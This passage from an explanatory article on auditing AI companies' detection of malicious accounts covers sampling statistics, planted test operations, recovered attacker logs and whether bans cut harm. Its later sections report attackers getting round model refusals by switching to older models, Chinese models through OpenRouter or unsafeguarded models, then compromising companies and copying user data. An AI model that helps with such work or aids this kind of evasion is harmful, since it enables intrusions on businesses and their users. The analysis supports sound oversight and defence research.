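If reviewers find no malicious accounts in a sample of 5,000, the true rate in the group could still be as high as about three in 5,000 at 95% confidence, which would be about 5,900 accounts. The company's detection rate could therefore be anywhere from 23% to 69%, even before allowing for sampling error in the middle group. To reduce the upper limit from 5,900 to 500, reviewers would have to read the records of about 60,000 accounts, nearly all of which belong to innocent people.

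Planted operations would intrude much less on customers. The auditor could hire testers to run realistic attacks against systems the auditor owns, without telling the company's enforcement staff, and record how many of their accounts the company bans and how soon. The auditor would know how many operations there were, so the detection rate would be easy to calculate. But that rate would apply only to attacks like these, and testers may lack the patience or resources of a real espionage group.

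Recovered logs could provide a third test. Researchers could give the AI company the account details from each case and ask whether it had banned the account before they got in touch. If it had banned eight of 20 accounts, its estimated detection rate for careless attackers would be 40%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 19% to 64%, but even that range would be more informative than a list of successful bans.

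All three tests need the dates of the first violation, first flag, first human review and ban. If an account was flagged in its first week but nobody read the flag for two months, the company needs more reviewers or a better way to rank flags. If the account was never flagged, the company needs better detectors. An auditor would have to report separately on customers with zero data retention, because there may be no conversations left to examine.

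Reviewers would also have to agree on what counts as malicious. Cisco Talos found one set of logs that seemed to belong to a legitimate bug bounty researcher, who had a written scope and more than 40 carefully documented findings. Another user produced a report for a security company but also attacked a shared server that, by the user's own account, did not belong to the application being tested. If experts with the full logs can't agree on such cases, the auditor should calculate the detection rate twice, counting the disputed cases first as misuse and then as legitimate work, and publish the range.

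### Whether bans reduce harm or move it

Catching an operation doesn't necessarily reduce harm, because the operator may continue with another model. According to Sela, the attacker behind the campaign against online retailers directed it with Claude Opus 4.6 after newer Anthropic models had refused requests, and used Chinese models from the GLM and DeepSeek families to look for flaws and break in. All these models were available through OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models, so switching was probably easy.

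The safeguards on the newer models made them refuse, but the attacker still compromised dozens of companies. A stricter safeguard on a new model does little against attackers who can do the same work with an older model from the same company. Anthropic could strengthen the safeguards on its older models or withdraw those models, but this would also affect honest customers. Even then, the attacker would still have had the Chinese models. A moderate price increase would not have deterred the attacker much either, since a completed scan cost about $25 on average, according to the attacker's own records.

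Cisco Talos describes another attacker who spent a long time trying to persuade a model to help attack apps on the messaging service Telegram. After it refused, the attacker switched to a model without safeguards, which did the work quickly. In one case, the attacker's agent copied a database with records of more than 1,300 users. The refusals delayed the attacks but don't seem to have prevented them.

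A change of model isn't always a response to safeguards. Aur0ra's operators used Anthropic's models almost exclusively at first and later added others, including models from xAI and Moonshot. Markovic reports Sophos's suggestion that they may have switched because they had moved from building tools to carrying out break-ins. They may have found that other models suited the new work better.

Researchers who rely on recovered logs probably overestimate how often banned attackers switch to another model, because those who give up leave no later attacks to investigate. For example, a company might ban 100 equally harmful operators, of whom 40 stop, 40 switch to a weaker model and do half as much harm, and 20 switch to another model and do as much harm as before. The bans would have reduced the total harm by 60%, but researchers who recovered logs only from the 60 who continued would find that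 all of them had switched models.

Researchers could measure the effect more directly for ransomware groups, because many of them publish their victims' names on websites. If an AI company told researchers when it had banned a group, they could compare the number of new victims listed before and after the ban. They would also need to compare the group with similar ones that had not lost their accounts, since ransomware groups grow and decline for many other reasons. The sites list only some victims, but that would matter less if the share listed stayed about the same.
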